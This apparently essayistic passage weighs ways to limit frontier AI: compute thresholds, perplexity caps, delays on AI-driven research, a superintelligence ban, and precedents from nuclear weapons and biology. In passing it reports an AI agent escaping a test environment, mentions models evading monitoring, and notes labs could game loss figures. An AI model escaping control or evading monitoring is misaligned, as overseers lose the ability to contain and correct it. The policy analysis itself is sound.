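*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has the advantage of depending on physical things. The most advanced chips come from a handful of manufacturers, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Policymakers have already set compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act applies extra duties from 10²⁵.

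Compute is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish added that many used far fewer. A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore have allowed most of these models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

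Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year. After two years, a company under a cap of 10²⁶ operations could match what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ at the start. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²⁴, and lower it again the following year. Rivals can't converge on a changing limit without an authority to set it. The Berkeley draft avoids this by restricting research on algorithms, but inspectors then have to police work that can be done on a whiteboard, which is much harder than counting chips.

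### Perplexity

A perplexity limit would cover some of the progress that a compute cap misses. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If the model assigns probability *q* to the actual next token, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. The average loss over a long text is the *log-perplexity*, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power.

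For example, suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which average 0.69, so the perplexity is 2. This equals the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. A better model gives real text higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives OpenAI's own log-perplexities: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, and admits that he doesn't know what they will be. That makes it hard to say why a limit should go at one number and not the next. (If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a perplexity of exactly 2 falls inside that window, so the industry could at least have a round number.)

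Companies also measure perplexity differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 90 on the same page. One splits the page into 100 tokens and scores 0.90, while the other splits it into 130 and scores 0.69. A rule that set its limit between these scores without adjusting for token count would stop the second model and allow the first. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard, and they are probably right, since a rule could use loss per character. But each company also uses its own test text.

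Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things such as solving problems and writing working code. This can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

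| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models came almost three years apart.

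Companies could also cheat easily. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's warning that a lab could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Honest companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He said Anthropic had evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises had contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays a further worry that labs would use the time to find better ways to train.

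These objections seem right, though they come from a competitor that a naive perplexity limit would have stopped first. Kaplan would rather track the finished model's overall ability, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. This would measure the danger better but make a worse focal point, because the companies would have to agree on several numbers and on what to do when those numbers conflicted.

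### AI research by AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. If each round is faster than the last, people might soon be unable to follow what is happening. Most of these proposals aim to prevent such self-improvement from happening without human oversight, and the rule "people direct AI research" is about as easy to state as "people decide on nuclear launches".

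It also has the same weakness. An AI can suggest an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the results, and a researcher can approve each step in a few seconds. Nobody outside the company would know whether the researcher understood any of it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a rule that inspectors could check more easily. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Suppose the company needs 60 days to produce each generation with the help of the last. A 30-day wait would lengthen the cycle by half, to 90 days. If AI later cut the work to 10 days, the same wait would quadruple the cycle, to 40 days. A fixed wait therefore slows research most when it is fastest. An auditor could check compliance from records of who used which model and when, although companies would argue about when training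 had finished and whether a model had advanced the frontier.

### Banning the ambition

The Future of Life Institute objects in the preamble to its Statement that superintelligence is the "stated goal" of many leading companies, which hope to reach it within ten years. A law could forbid them to pursue it. Such a law would do little to limit the technology, because a company could remove the word from its website and continue the same work. It might do more to stigmatise the goal. A company that had to hide its purpose would find it harder to raise money and to recruit people who wanted to be proud of their work.

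The American government is making the word "superintelligence" more respectable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover even simple chatbots.

### Could Tannenwald's pathways lead here?

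Opponents of superintelligence have much more public support than opponents of the atomic bomb had in 1945, when most Americans approved of its use on Japan. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites a poll by the Statement's organisers in which 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. A 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, found that 63% of American voters supported rules to prevent superintelligence. Because the questions differed, the two figures are a poor basis for inferring a trend, but they don't suggest that opposition is growing quickly.

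The polls also don't show how people would answer if a ban meant giving something up. The experiments on Iran suggest a better test. Pollsters could tell some respondents that China was a year from superintelligence, tell others that superintelligence would probably cure Alzheimer's disease, and see how much of the 64% support for a ban remained.

Scientists have joined this campaign earlier than they joined the one against the bomb, and some of the most prominent, including Geoffrey Hinton, helped to invent the technology. Pachocki and Kaplan go less far, but their calls for limits carry weight because they know what their companies' unreleased models can do. It would have been odd for the head of a bomb laboratory to publish data on rising explosive power and ask his rivals to help him slow down. But Pachocki and Kaplan also weaken the stigma by continuing to build what they warn about,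 because it is hard to make something disgraceful when respectable people do it every day.

Faith leaders also signed the Statement, among them Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI. Religious bodies could supply an objection that doesn't depend on the risk of accidents, for instance that people should not make a successor to themselves. Superintelligence would then be forbidden however safe engineers made it. But clergy signing a statement is much weaker opposition than Canon Collins and his crowd of 5,000 offered.

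States without frontier AI would share the danger and receive less of the profit, so they have good reason to object. Some also have leverage that the non-aligned countries lacked. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which builds the machines that manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips. Many poorer countries, however, mainly fear getting too little AI. On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported, António Guterres asked all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was asking them to manage the technology, which these governments can support much more easily than a ban.

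Rival powers competed to appear more moral about nuclear weapons, which helped the taboo even when their motives were cynical. Such competition is mostly missing for superintelligence. No government with advanced AI has made calls for a ban a theme of its propaganda.

### Two trillion dollars

Investors don't behave as though a taboo were forming. On the day Trump renamed AI, he gathered the heads of the industry at the White House to sign an accord on "Super Intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted one page of commitments, including outside evaluation and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies for policing themselves and promised not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

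According to Basu, a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic planning for a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's warning reads like a routine risk disclosure. Under a strong norm, it would frighten investors away, much as few people would buy shares in a company that planned to sell nerve gas.

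There is a little evidence of restraint. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A company strengthens a norm more by giving up money than by signing a statement. But OpenAI was responding to a particular failure, and two months later Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

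### Useful things that people held back from making

Biologists offer better precedents than soldiers because they have given up research that could have helped people. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. Laboratories complied until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. Regulators loosened the rules as the work proved less dangerous than feared, and genetic engineering went on to produce human insulin. This sequence roughly matches the Statement's two conditions.

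The norm against creating gene-edited children has also survived a breach. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to imitate him. American start-ups have since raised money to work on embryo editing, so the norm may not last.

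The closest parallel to forbidding superintelligence before it exists is probably the case against *mirror life*, bacteria that nobody has yet made, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that nobody could recall them once they had spread. The scientists argued against creating mirror life, though some of them had previously hoped to do so. No accident had prompted their warning, which gives some support to the view that restraint on AI doesn't require a disaster first.

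None of these scientists was giving up a weapon or a business worth trillions of dollars. Scientists who tried to prevent the development of the hydrogen bomb failed. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They suggested inviting other nations to pledge not to build it, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anybody who cheated. Their proposal covered a recognisable category of weapon and had the support of eminent scientists, but Truman ordered work to go ahead three months later, largely because he expected the Soviet Union to build the bomb anyway.

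Supporters of a ban can still point out that few companies can train the most advanced models, that these companies depend on a short supply chain for their chips, and that several of their leaders say they want limits. Nobody relies on superintelligence yet, so people could keep the AI they already use under a ban. The fear of superintelligence is also partly selfish, because a system that escaped control would endanger whoever built it, whereas a hydrogen bomb mainly endangers the people it falls on.

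*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, a post on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, presents autonomous weapons as an easier case on which governments could practise for governing advanced AI. Both involve arms races, secrecy and systems that become less predictable as they improve. The weapons are also unpopular with the public and with AI researchers, and few strong interest groups backed them when the post appeared. By agreeing a treaty, rival governments would learn how to negotiate about software and show that they can refuse to hand some decisions to machines.

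Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons could be useful practice for restraining superintelligence, but it can also go badly. If autonomous weapons are the easiest subject for military powers to agree on, the outcome of the Geneva talks is a bad sign for anything harder. Even success might not transfer, because diplomats would be learning to restrain how armies use weapons, when the harder task is to stop companies from making a product that people want to buy.

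### What a ban might cost

Many opponents doubt that a ban could last. They argue that as algorithms improve, smaller and smaller groups could build the forbidden system, until inspectors had to watch ordinary data centres. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, argues in reply to Davidmanheim that if companies stop training big models but continue their research, better methods will accumulate, and the pause will probably end as soon as somebody steals them. He prefers limits on compute, and thinks any limit has to slow research as well as training.

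A ban strict enough to avoid this might be dangerous in other ways. The enforcers would need to know what every large computer was doing and what many scientists were working on. A government with those powers could misuse them or secretly exempt its own military laboratory.

Delay would also lead to deaths if superintelligence could cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everybody dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if superintelligence prevented every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points.

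This arithmetic favours waiting on almost any serious estimate of the danger, but only if waiting reduces the danger. It would if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems. If only the careful companies stopped, or if a long pause ended in a sudden rush with better chips and methods, the same year of waiting could result in 6 million deaths and also increase the danger.
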